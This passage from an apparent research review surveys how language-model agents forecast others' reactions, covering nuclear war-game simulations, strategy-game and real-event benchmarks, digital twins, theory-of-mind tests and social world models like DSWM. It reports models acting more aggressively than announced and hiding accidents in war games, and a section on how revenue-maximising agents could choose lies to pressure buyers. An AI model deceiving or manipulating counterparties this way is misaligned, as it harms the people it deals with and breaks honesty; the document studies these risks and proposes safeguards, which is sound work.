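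The models chose from verbal descriptions, but each option had a hidden score. Returning to the starting position was 0, nuclear signaling 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons 450, the threat of a strategic strike 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The scores make it possible to compare the forecasts with the actual moves:

| Forecaster | Average error | Average amount by which the opponent's move exceeded the forecast | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
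|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Each model faced different opponents, so their tasks weren't all the same. GPT-5.2 made about 280 forecasts, and 80 of them came from a quiet 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Without that game, its average error would probably be larger. Some errors were unavoidable because the simulation occasionally raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to represent an accident.

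The most damaging errors came near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude forecast only a nuclear demonstration (a score of 250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike (a score of 850) and won. Its earlier restraint was a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose, because in those earlier turns it still had time to recover.

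After 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. Opponents de-escalated even less often after the other side used nuclear weapons, though Payne gives the rate as 14% in one place and 18% in another. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so the 27% partly reflects one model's reputation. That figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

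The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Backing down therefore put a side at an immediate disadvantage, but the models refused to compromise even more than the rules required. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

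In 18 of the 21 games, an accident raised a model's action above the level it had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident. The prompts suggested that the model could tell its opponent, but none ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An opponent might not have believed the explanation, but without one it could respond only to the action it saw.

### Can an agent predict a copy of itself?

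If an agent knows that the other party runs on the same model, it can ask what it would do in the other's place. An exact copy that received the same text and made no random choices would give the same answer. Language models usually choose partly at random, though, so the agent can at best predict the odds. If a model picks one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two copies will agree only 68% of the time.

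An agent predicting what a copy of itself will do also has to imagine the copy's position, not its own. On turn 7 of Payne's game between two Claudes, one copy threatened a strategic strike (a score of 850), while the other chose a lesser nuclear threat (350). They had different roles, forces and leaders, and the first had been far behind two turns earlier. If each had assumed the other would make the same choice as itself, both forecasts would have been off by 500 points.

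Changing a sentence or two of an agent's instructions can have a similar effect. Fish and colleagues put a GPT-4 agent whose instructions emphasized profit against one whose instructions mentioned the benefit of lower prices. The second agent charged less and earned more. Even an agent that knows the other's instructions may misjudge their effect. Economic theory suggests that agents told to prefer earlier profits to later ones will lower their prices, because future retaliation should matter less to them. When the researchers gave agents this instruction, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

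The method is even riskier when the other agent is a different model. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Claude described it as deliberate in its private reasoning. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency.

Wang and colleagues used a more careful version of the idea in MetaMind. The agent first learns to infer its own goals from its past actions, and it can check its inferences because it knows those goals. It then infers the goals of others from their actions in the same way. In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, MetaMind's win rate was 54% higher than that of comparable systems without central training. Teammates with a common goal are probably the easiest case for this method, because they resemble the agent most.

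Predicting a copy perfectly doesn't always help an agent coordinate with it. Suppose two self-driving cars with the same planner reach a narrow gap at the same moment. Each knows it would yield if the other went first, so it expects the other to yield, and both go. If both then notice the danger, both stop. Reasoning further about each other won't break the tie, because both cars reach the same conclusion. If each car instead independently goes with a probability of one half, exactly one will go in half of the attempts, on average. A rule based on some difference between them, such as giving priority to the car on the right, works the first time.

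## How well do language models predict how others will respond?

Most of the people and programs an agent deals with are not copies of it. In the refund case, the agent could try to predict four different things about the travel site:

- how many complaints the support desk will get next month, which is a trend;
- whether the staff care more about saving money or clearing the queue, which is a hidden aim;
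- how a chargeback would change what they do, which is the effect of an intervention;
- what the manager who reads message 12 will decide, which depends on one particular person.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. An agent choosing between actions mainly needs the third, which is also the hardest to test because nobody can observe how the same support desk responds both with and without the chargeback.

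### A game that researchers can run twice

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models' forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. Each of its 475 worlds has three to ten civilizations run by the game's built-in programs. At four points in each world, a language model reads a report on recent events and forecasts quantities such as cities, military units and enemies. The researchers then describe a change to the saved game, such as destroying some cities or making one civilization more aggressive, and the model forecasts again. The researchers also run the game forward with and without the change.

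The difference between the two forecasts is the predicted effect, $\hat d$, and the difference between the two runs is the actual effect, $d$. For each of the eleven kinds of change, the score for size is

$$1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0. If a change gives a civilization 10 extra military units, a forecast of 5 scores 0.5. A forecast of 25 scores −0.5, even though it correctly predicts an increase.

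These are the results for five of the eleven models when they could see every civilization. The trend score is 0 for extending the recent trend and 1 for a perfect forecast. The column on aims shows how often the model correctly ranked a pair of civilizations on traits such as aggression, where guessing gets 50%.

| Forecaster | Trend | Hidden aims | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
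| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 54% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 50% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 50% | 61% | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 56% | 63% | −0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 50% | 57% | −0.65 |
| Expert-aided system | 0.37 | 56% | 76% | +0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 59% | 71% | +0.39 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave no usable answer almost a third of the time, and those cases counted as wrong. All eleven predicted the size of effects less accurately than always predicting no change. Claude Opus 5 came closest, and reached +0.01 in a version where it saw only what one civilization could see. Its scores are less certain than most because the researchers limited costs by testing it and GPT-5.6 Sol on a tenth of the decision points.

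The ceilings are low partly because a change also alters the random numbers that the game draws afterward, so the two runs diverge by chance. The ceilings are also rough estimates, as the expert-aided system's 76% on direction shows. But chance can't explain the negative scores, since a forecast of no effect always scores 0.

A model can often be right about direction and still score below zero. Suppose every effect has the same size, and a model gets the direction right 65% of the time. It scores 0.30 if it always predicts the correct size, zero if it overstates every effect by 30%, and −0.70 if it doubles every effect. Shrinking all of a real model's forecasts by the same proportion wouldn't fix them, though. Among forecasts with the right direction, 17% to 35% were more than twice the actual effect, depending on the model, but 9% to 33% were less than half of it.

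### Reacting to changes that hardly matter

Li and colleagues paired each real change with a placebo, a change of the same kind that should make little or no difference. For example, one real change raised a civilization's aggression by 90 points, and its placebo raised it by 3. A good forecaster would barely move its forecast after a placebo. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its forecasts by an average of 0.17 standardized units after both real changes and placebos. Claude Opus 5 moved its forecasts by an average of 0.07 after real changes and 0.06 after placebos. Opus revised its forecasts less than any other model. This probably explains much of its lead, because a model that hardly moves its forecasts will score close to zero.

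The models seem to treat the mere mention of a change as a sign that something important will follow. An agent that does this could choose the worse of two versions of an email. For example, it might reject the better version because it predicts that adding "today" to a request will annoy the staff, when they wouldn't notice the word.

Models predicted responses better when they had information about the responders. The expert-aided system was GPT-5.6 Sol with calculation tools and a manual on the game's rules and on patterns from 447 other worlds. Its score for predicting the size of effects rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and it adjusted its forecasts only about a seventh as much after placebos as after real changes. In a smaller test, another model received notes on three earlier games. Its score rose from −0.51 to −0.28 for real changes, but it rose by about the same amount for placebos, so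 the model may mostly have learned to expect smaller effects.

The models did little better than chance at inferring aims, as would almost anyone. Even a statistical model with detailed records of each civilization's last 80 turns ranked only 59% of pairs correctly. Still, GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting trends, did no better than chance at inferring aims. Across the eleven models, trend scores rose with a general index of capability (a rank correlation of 0.84), but scores on aims did not (0.07).

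Models have also missed a responder's rule when it was easy to find. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had people and six language models play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. Anyone who notices this pattern can win easily. For example, if your paper has just beaten its rock, it will play rock again, so you can win by playing paper again. Against this program, people won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost, whereas the models lost an average of 6.4 more than they won. The models weren't just bad at the game, since they did better than people against a program with a different rule. The models tested were early reasoning models and their predecessors, and current ones may spot the pattern.

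### What a game can't say about people

Freeciv's civilizations are programs, and Li and colleagues had to modify them so that traits such as aggression made enough difference to be worth predicting. People can react in ways these programs don't, such as taking offense, wondering why they received a message or telling friends about the sender. Language models have also read far more about people than about Freeciv's programs, so they might predict people better than these results suggest.

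The researchers made the changes by editing the saved game, not through a player's moves. Many of the effects were direct, such as the population lost when a city disappears. The score for size therefore mixes reactions with direct consequences, and a model could get either wrong.

Models with higher overall scores in the game also tend to score higher in real-world forecasting contests, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But each of the four comparisons covers only four to six models, and in three of them the general capability index predicted the contest results slightly better than the game did. Newer models are improving at the game. On a composite of all its tasks, where 100 is the estimated ceiling, GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 in a small sample, compared with 29.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 51.2 for the expert-aided system.

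### Real events with the names changed

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models forecast real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, an escalation of US tariffs, and a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan. To keep the models from recalling what had happened, the researchers replaced every name and shifted each event's dates by up to 180 days. The models read a timeline of news and public opinion up to a certain day, then estimated how likely some developments were and the dates on which others would occur.

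GPT-5.5 did best of six models, scoring 75.0 out of 100 over 125 cutoff days. A forecaster who always says 50%, or always picks the middle of the possible period, scores about 50. The models seem to have relied little on memory, because restoring the real names and dates raised the scores for probabilities by only one point on average.

The 75 is hard to interpret because the score for probabilities can reward exaggeration, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. It is 100 minus the average distance, in percentage points, between the forecast and what happened. If something has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect 58 points, while one who says 100% can expect 70. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how extreme their forecasts were. However, the researchers found that the models ranked in the same order under two proper rules.

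These events are mostly reactions of governments to one another and of the public to governments. But the forecaster only observes them, so the test is closer to forecasting trends than to predicting the effect of an action. Dates in the library dispute were especially hard to predict. No model scored above 63.2 on them, whereas GPT-5.5 scored 85.4 on the dates in the tariff dispute. Five events are too few to show whether small disputes between individuals are generally harder to forecast. One of the tested systems made its forecasts by simulating a social network of artificial users, and it did no better than the language model it was built on.

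### Good at averages, poor at individuals

Experiments on people provide the missing comparison, because researchers treat two groups differently and measure the difference in how they respond. In the strongest result from this work, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. A model that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation, so the predicted sizes could be wrong. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, review later studies and report that models often recover the direction of effects but can distort their size, much as they did in Freeciv.

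A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as one specific person, based on what that person has said before. For the dataset Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions each. The twins predicted their answers to other questions with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects the researchers tested.

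Much of the 71.7% comes from partial credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) explains that on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. If three people answer 4, 5 and 6, a model that answers 5 every time scores 89% without any information about them. In a follow-up study with people from the same pool, twins given a person's full record reached 74.8% accuracy, twins given only basic facts such as age and sex reached 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person reached 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%.

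*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins and other simulated people with a simpler forecast, the average of everyone else's answers to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. An agent seldom has that average, so a language model that can estimate it is still useful, but the model is mainly estimating what people in general would say.

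Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's departures from the average are random, and therefore unpredictable, using questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and dislike cilantro more than most. The language-model twins captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

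Training the models further on people's answers made them worse at predicting how individuals would respond. In one dataset, the training widened the spread of the simulated answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the simulated group looked more realistic, but the model captured 60% less of what was specific to each person and question.

Twins do better when they have relevant information. On ten questions about support for policies, they captured about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people, compared with less than 1% on 29 other questions. Relevance may also explain why Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with twins of 500 Germans, which they based on hundreds of each person's answers in a long-running national survey. In their best version, twins' answers correlated with people's at 0.59 on average, compared with about 0.20 in the American follow-up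 study. For an agent about to contact someone, a record of how that person responded to similar messages would probably be more useful than a long biography.

Forecasts close to the average are least accurate for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social media posts and asked them to answer a personality test as those people would. The models often stayed near the middle of the scale and failed to identify people with very high or low scores. These were old models, and the study tested personality scores rather than reactions, but a similar error would be serious in a mass mailing. An agent that expects mild indifference to an unwanted thank-you email will be roughly right about most recipients but will fail to predict a strong reaction like Rob Pike's.

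### Assistants that resemble people less

AI companies first train a base model to continue all kinds of text, then turn it into an assistant with further training, called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. It measured how much probability each model gave to what people did. The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every direct comparison.

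The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but they have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. The study covered only models with public weights, so the gap may differ in the commercial models that run many agents.

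Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human habits with correct answers. A base model can learn people's shortcuts and predictable mistakes from their writing, and training for correct reasoning then removes them. Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices, predicted behavior better than its base model, even in experiments unlike those in its training data. An agent could perhaps use one model to plan and another, closer to a base model, to predict how people will respond.

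### Expecting people to be sensible

This training likely makes models overestimate how rationally people will act. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of real human choices. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which a person always takes the option that pays the most on average. For example, the theory says that someone offered either $45 or a coin toss for $100 will take the coin toss, since it's worth $50 on average, but plenty of people would take the $45.

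This error amounts to setting $\lambda$ too high in the noisy best-response formula. In the refund case, an agent that makes this error would not foresee an exasperated manager spending more than $480 on lawyers.

Like language models, people assume that others are more rational than they really are. When Liu and colleagues gave models and people the same decisions to interpret, the two drew very similar conclusions about the decision makers. This may be why a model's wrong forecast can look convincing to the person who reviews it. The shared assumption also limits what models can learn from more text, because much of what people write about others' motives contains it.

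More recent, indirect evidence suggests that the tendency could persist. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the American follow-up study listed excessive rationality among five distortions in its twins. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. The more advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, where people tend to go wrong, but their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's. These were the models' own answers rather than predictions of what people would do, so a model that answered rationally might still predict human mistakes correctly.

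### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

Predicting a reaction also depends on keeping track of what the other person knows. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%.

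| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 nearly always recognized that Mary couldn't know about the mold, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that the person would act as if they knew. It scored worse than guessing on the last question because it often blamed people for ignoring something they couldn't see.

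Asking models to reason step by step helped only a little. In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control, without considering that the neighbor couldn't see the snake. Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting what people would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. The models evidently had the knowledge but often didn't use it until reminded. Similarly, the AI Village agents could explain why unwanted emails annoy people, but only after people had complained.

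In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß repeated the test on three small open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on identifying what people knew and 28.9% on predicting what they would do. A reminder raised the prediction score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers run the test. Worked examples also improved the model's predictions, but further worsened its judgments of whether the behavior was reasonable.

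These models are all small or old by now, and the strongest current ones may have narrowed the gap. Where it remains, an agent could misread an ordinary dispute. The agent in the refund case knows that its customer is honest and that the cancellation was genuine, but the support staff see only a stranger who keeps writing. If the agent forgets that the staff don't know what it knows, it will expect them to show the sympathy its customer deserves, when 40 messages are likely to make them suspicious. Its developers could have it write down what the staff know before it predicts their reply.

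## Does simulating reactions before acting lead to better actions?

Some methods for simulating reactions also begin by writing down what the other party knows. The agent then predicts how people would respond to each of its options before choosing one, much as the web agent WebDreamer predicts the webpage each action would lead to. If every forecast looks bad, the agent can revise its plan or ask someone. In the refund case, it could simulate how the travel site would respond to another message, to a chargeback, and to a question about what evidence the staff need.

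### One draft, one forecast

*Social World Models* proposes a structured record of each moment in an interaction, listing the state of the scene, what each participant observes and believes, and what each one does. In the refund case, the record would list what the customer knows separately from what the staff have seen. A language model fills in the record from an ordinary description.

Models usually answered questions about what people believed or wanted more accurately when given these records along with a story or conversation, with scores rising in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On one test, OpenAI's o1 improved from 83.5% to 94.3% with records written by the smaller o3-mini. A plain bulleted list worked about as well as a formal data format, so the benefit seems to come from stating the beliefs explicitly. When o1 wrote the records itself, about 80% of the wrong answers sampled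 came from mistakes in the records.

Foresee and Act, the paper's method for choosing actions, has the agent draft an action, then revise it once after a language model predicts the next record, including how others might interpret the action. The researchers tested this on difficult scenes from SOTOPIA, a role-play benchmark in which two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4o always played the partner, and an evaluator scored how fully the agent achieved its goal. Most pairings of an agent with a predictor did better than the agent alone, by up to 18%, but some did no better or slightly worse. Llama 4 was a much weaker agent than GPT-4.1 but an equally useful predictor.

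The gain was larger in competitive scenes than in cooperative ones. The researchers suggest the agent was using information about its partner's goals. The score covers only the agent's own goal, so in a competitive scene a higher score may mean the partner did worse.

### Fifty responses to the same offer

Foresee and Act predicts a single future. Suppose a seller is choosing between asking $90 and asking $80, and the buyer will probably accept either. A model that predicts only the likeliest response forecasts a sale both times, so the seller asks $90. But if the buyer would accept $90 with a probability of 60% and $80 with a probability of 90%, the expected revenues are

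$$0.6 \times 90 = 54 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 80 = 72.$$

The seller should ask $80 unless the chance of a sale at $90 is above 80%.

This example comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*. Their system, DSWM, predicts several possible responses to each action. If response $k$ has probability $p_k$ and leads to an average outcome of $\mu_k$, then action $a$ is worth

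$$\hat v(a) = \sum_k p_k\,\mu_k.$$

To train it, the researchers saved a simulated conversation at a decision point, took the same action from there 50 times, and had language models playing the other parties respond each time. They grouped similar responses but kept acceptances and counteroffers separate even when their wording was similar. If 30 of the 50 responses fell into one group, they gave that group a probability of 60%. They also recorded outcomes such as revenue, trust or leaked secrets, in some cases after continuing the conversation to its end.

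A small language model with 4 billion parameters then learned to produce the groups, probabilities and outcomes directly from the conversation and the proposed action. It first learned to imitate 12,247 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded forecasts that matched the simulated responses and their outcomes, even if the wording or grouping differed.

With DSWM, the agent proposes up to four actions, and DSWM forecasts the responses to each. Software rules out actions with unusually severe predicted downsides, such as privacy violations, and any action that another one matches or beats on every measure. The agent sees the forecasts and chooses from the remaining actions.

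### What the extra futures add

Pham and colleagues tested DSWM in five simulated settings, two of which it had not seen in training. The models playing the agent and the other parties were also new to it. DSWM had the best average on 13 of 15 measures, though several of these overlap. One exception was how accurately agents answered questions about information in a scene, where DSWM scored 0.88 and Foresee and Act scored 0.95. The other exception was serious privacy violations, where the version of DSWM from before the reinforcement learning did slightly better.

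One of the settings was a negotiation between a customer and a business, based on scenarios from Magentic Marketplace. These are the customer's average gains, in the scenario's currency, when the agent represented the customer:

| How the agent chose | Customer's gain |
|---|---|
| One action, no forecast | 180 |
| Several actions, no forecast | 195 |
| Foresee and Act | 188 |
| One sampled response per action | 206 |
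| Average outcome per action, no responses | 209 |
| Search through many imagined conversations | 239 |
| 30 sampled responses per action | 256 |
| DSWM, likeliest response only | 244 |
| DSWM, all responses treated as equally likely | 255 |
| Full DSWM | 273 |

Considering several actions added about 15 to the gain even without a forecast. DSWM's forecasts added another 77. About 48 of that remained when the agent used only the most likely response, so a good forecast of that response provided most of the benefit in this negotiation. Using only the most likely response lowered the main score in all five settings. Treating all responses as equally likely also lowered it in all five, though only from 8.21 to 8.16 out of 10 in SOTOPIA.

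In four of the settings, agents also did better when they could read the predicted responses as well as the predicted scores. In those same settings, letting the agent choose an action worked better than automatically taking the one with the highest predicted score.

In SOTOPIA, DSWM produced its forecasts almost five times as fast as the obvious alternative, sampling 30 responses per action, and generated about a sixteenth as much text.

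### Why a good simulator may not help

Qian and colleagues found that access to a perfect simulator made most agents perform worse, and that heavy use didn't guarantee a benefit. Llama 4 Maverick called the simulator in 99.6% of the game and robot tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 called it in 21% of them, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting made their results even worse.

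The agents misused predictions in about 15% of cases. Some kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though they may have called it more because the task was hard.

In separate tests with questions about images, the simulator generated pictures from the agent's instructions. Agents often used it to confirm a guess, and if the guess was wrong, the simulator could still produce a plausible picture that matched it. An agent in the refund case could likewise ask for a simulation of the staff giving in. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and comparing them.

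In DSWM, software requests a forecast for every proposed action, and the agent sees the results side by side. That may be why DSWM helped when the optional simulator tested by Qian and colleagues didn't, but their tests also used older agents and very different tasks.

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), language models negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle. Sellers who received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities described them accurately in their reasoning, but then gave the buyer more of what they wanted without getting enough in return. On average, buyers gained and sellers lost. Requiring each agent to plan what to give and what to ask for before every offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

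### Panels of simulated people

Companies also simulate groups of people to see how they might receive a product or policy. Much of this work builds on *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered questions as each of them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), in which simulated adults evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, cites the original finding that the simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

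In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 72.8% of people's survey answers when given their interviews and their answers to other survey questions. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of what people did in games with real money, such as whether they returned a partner's trust. Those games are more like the reactions an agent needs to predict than a survey is.

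Businesses are using such panels anyway. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), the pharmacy chain CVS consulted 400,000 simulated people about how to get patients to take their medicine. The supplier, Simile, says its responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the situation and the population. Its partner Gallup is testing the method independently. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, say that simulated answers will not replace real ones in Gallup's published estimates but could help test questions before a survey. Roytburg's *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (2026) reports that a cofounder of Aaru, which simulated nearly 2 million voters in New York's mayoral primary, tells clients not to trust the company's model.

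Panels can also help a planner notice people they have overlooked. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes a system that generates stakeholders for a proposed use of AI, such as the doctors and patients affected by a program that decides who needs surgery. The system then explains where their views of the risks conflict.

A panel of simulated people is hard to make realistic in every respect at once. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with the results of 12 human studies. Changes to the agents' design made them match people more closely on some effects and less closely on others.

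### Comparing forecasts with real reactions

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, compared simulated reactions with what the public said about real product and policy changes. Their system, built at PayPal, reads the documents that describe a change and simulates an online discussion among invented stakeholders. In 16 past cases, it anticipated 67% to 90% of the concerns people had raised, depending on which of four language models judged the match. The researchers couldn't measure how many of the other concerns it predicted were false alarms, because press reports gave only a partial list of the real ones. Its forecasts of whether people would be for or against a change were hardly better than always predicting opposition.

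They also tested whether the simulations helped four language models work out what had happened to 50 past decisions, such as whether the organization went ahead or delayed. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, just short of the 6-point threshold for success they had set in advance. GPT-5.2 improved from 46% to 66%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 84% to 80%. Claude scored 84% when given only the title of each decision, so it may have remembered some of the cases.

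When language models ran every stage of the system, its results were worse. It recommended going ahead with measures to limit the harm in 62% to 80% of cases, although that was the real outcome in only 20%. Khedar and colleagues attribute this to a pessimistic bias that grew as the stages built on one another. An agent with such a bias might avoid actions that nobody would mind.

These were reactions to companies' decisions, not to an agent's message or offer. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for tests that compared a forecast with a real person's response to an action chosen by a system or an experimenter. In a sample of 113 works, they found only two whose main evaluation did this. One predicted how learners would respond to the next step in a tutoring program, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed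 or fail. None of the 25 works on language models included such a test. The sample doesn't cover the whole field, so others may exist.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment to fill the gap. At one point in a negotiation with a person, a system would record the predicted chance that the person accepts if it makes a concession, and if it repeats its offer with a justification. It would then choose between the two messages at random. To pass, these forecasts would have to beat two simpler ones, one based only on the conversation so far and the other only on each message's average success rate. The random choice prevents the kind of error that made low offers look too successful in the purchasing agent's logs.

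More accurate predictions might not lead to better actions. In the tutoring study, one change improved the predictions but led the program to choose a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

### When the agent and simulator miss the same reaction

DSWM learned how language models respond, and Pham and colleagues tested it only with other language models, not with people. It worked with models that weren't used in training, so it learned more than the habits of particular models. But language models share habits that people lack. For example, the repeat of tau-bench with real people showed that simulated customers tend to be more polite and forthcoming than real ones.

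A simulator may also miss the same reactions the agent misses. Suppose each fails to foresee 20% of the angry reactions that the agent's actions would provoke. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both miss the same 20%, and the simulation adds confidence without improving accuracy. Khedar and colleagues therefore check their system's recommendations with a model from a different company. A simulator that has information the agent lacks, such as records of how this support desk treated earlier customers, could help more.

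Even a simulator with the right probabilities can miss rare reactions. If 1% of recipients would react furiously to an email, the chance that none of 50 simulated recipients does is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

If an email has a 1% chance of provoking a furious reaction, an agent would need about 300 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Suppose the email otherwise earns $15 on average, but a furious reaction costs $2,000. Sending it then loses about $5 on average, yet an agent that ran only 50 simulations would usually see no furious reaction and decide to send it.

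DSWM can also predict a rare reaction without showing it to the agent. The agent reads descriptions of only the two most likely responses to each action, although the others still affect the average outcome. Developers could also show the agent the worst plausible response, or ask the simulator directly who might be furious and why. Asking directly could bring up a reaction the model can already explain, such as anger at unsolicited email, without relying on random sampling to produce it.

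### When the forecast favors a lie

An agent that can predict what will upset people can also predict what will pressure them. Suppose the seller could falsely claim that someone else wants the item, and the simulator predicts that this would raise the chance of a sale at $90 from 60% to 85%. Lying would then bring in $76.50 on average, more than the expected revenue from the honest $80 offer, so a seller that maximizes revenue would lie.

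Neither method rules out deceiving the other party. Foresee and Act instructs the agent to use the other party's predicted thoughts to better achieve its own goal. In the negotiation between a customer and a business, DSWM ranked actions only by the payoff to the side it was helping. Its cost filter keeps only the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so if all four proposals are deceptive, the least deceptive will pass. Pham and colleagues say the filters aren't safety mechanisms, and call for any use with people to include disclosure that an AI is taking part, consent, and goals that take account of the other party's interests.

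An agent also needs accurate forecasts to avoid causing harm, so making them worse would not be a good solution. Developers can instead limit what the agent may propose, for example by removing false statements before any proposal is scored. True statements are harder to police, since an agent could time an offer for when the buyer is tired or worried. Developers can check whether a message would still work if the agent told the buyer why it chose that message. A lower price would pass this check, but an offer timed for when the buyer is tired probably wouldn't.

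### Asking first and starting small

An agent can often ask the person instead of simulating them. In the refund case, the agent could ask the staff in one message what evidence they need and when they expect to decide. Their answer would probably be more useful than many simulated ones, since the staff know the site's rules and simulated answers rely on guesses about them.

Asking also has drawbacks. A stranger may find the question as unwelcome as the action, and a buyer asked for the highest price they would pay has good reason to understate it. Sometimes the answer is already public. Any agent could have looked up Matplotlib's rule on AI contributions without taking the maintainers' time.

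When asking isn't practical, the agent can try the action on a small scale. The AI Village agents could have sent five thank-you emails and waited a week. If 30% of recipients would have complained, the chance of at least one complaint among the five would have been

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

If only 1% would have complained, the chance would have been about 5%. Small trials therefore reveal common reactions but usually miss rare ones. They also limit how many people an agent can upset before it learns anything.

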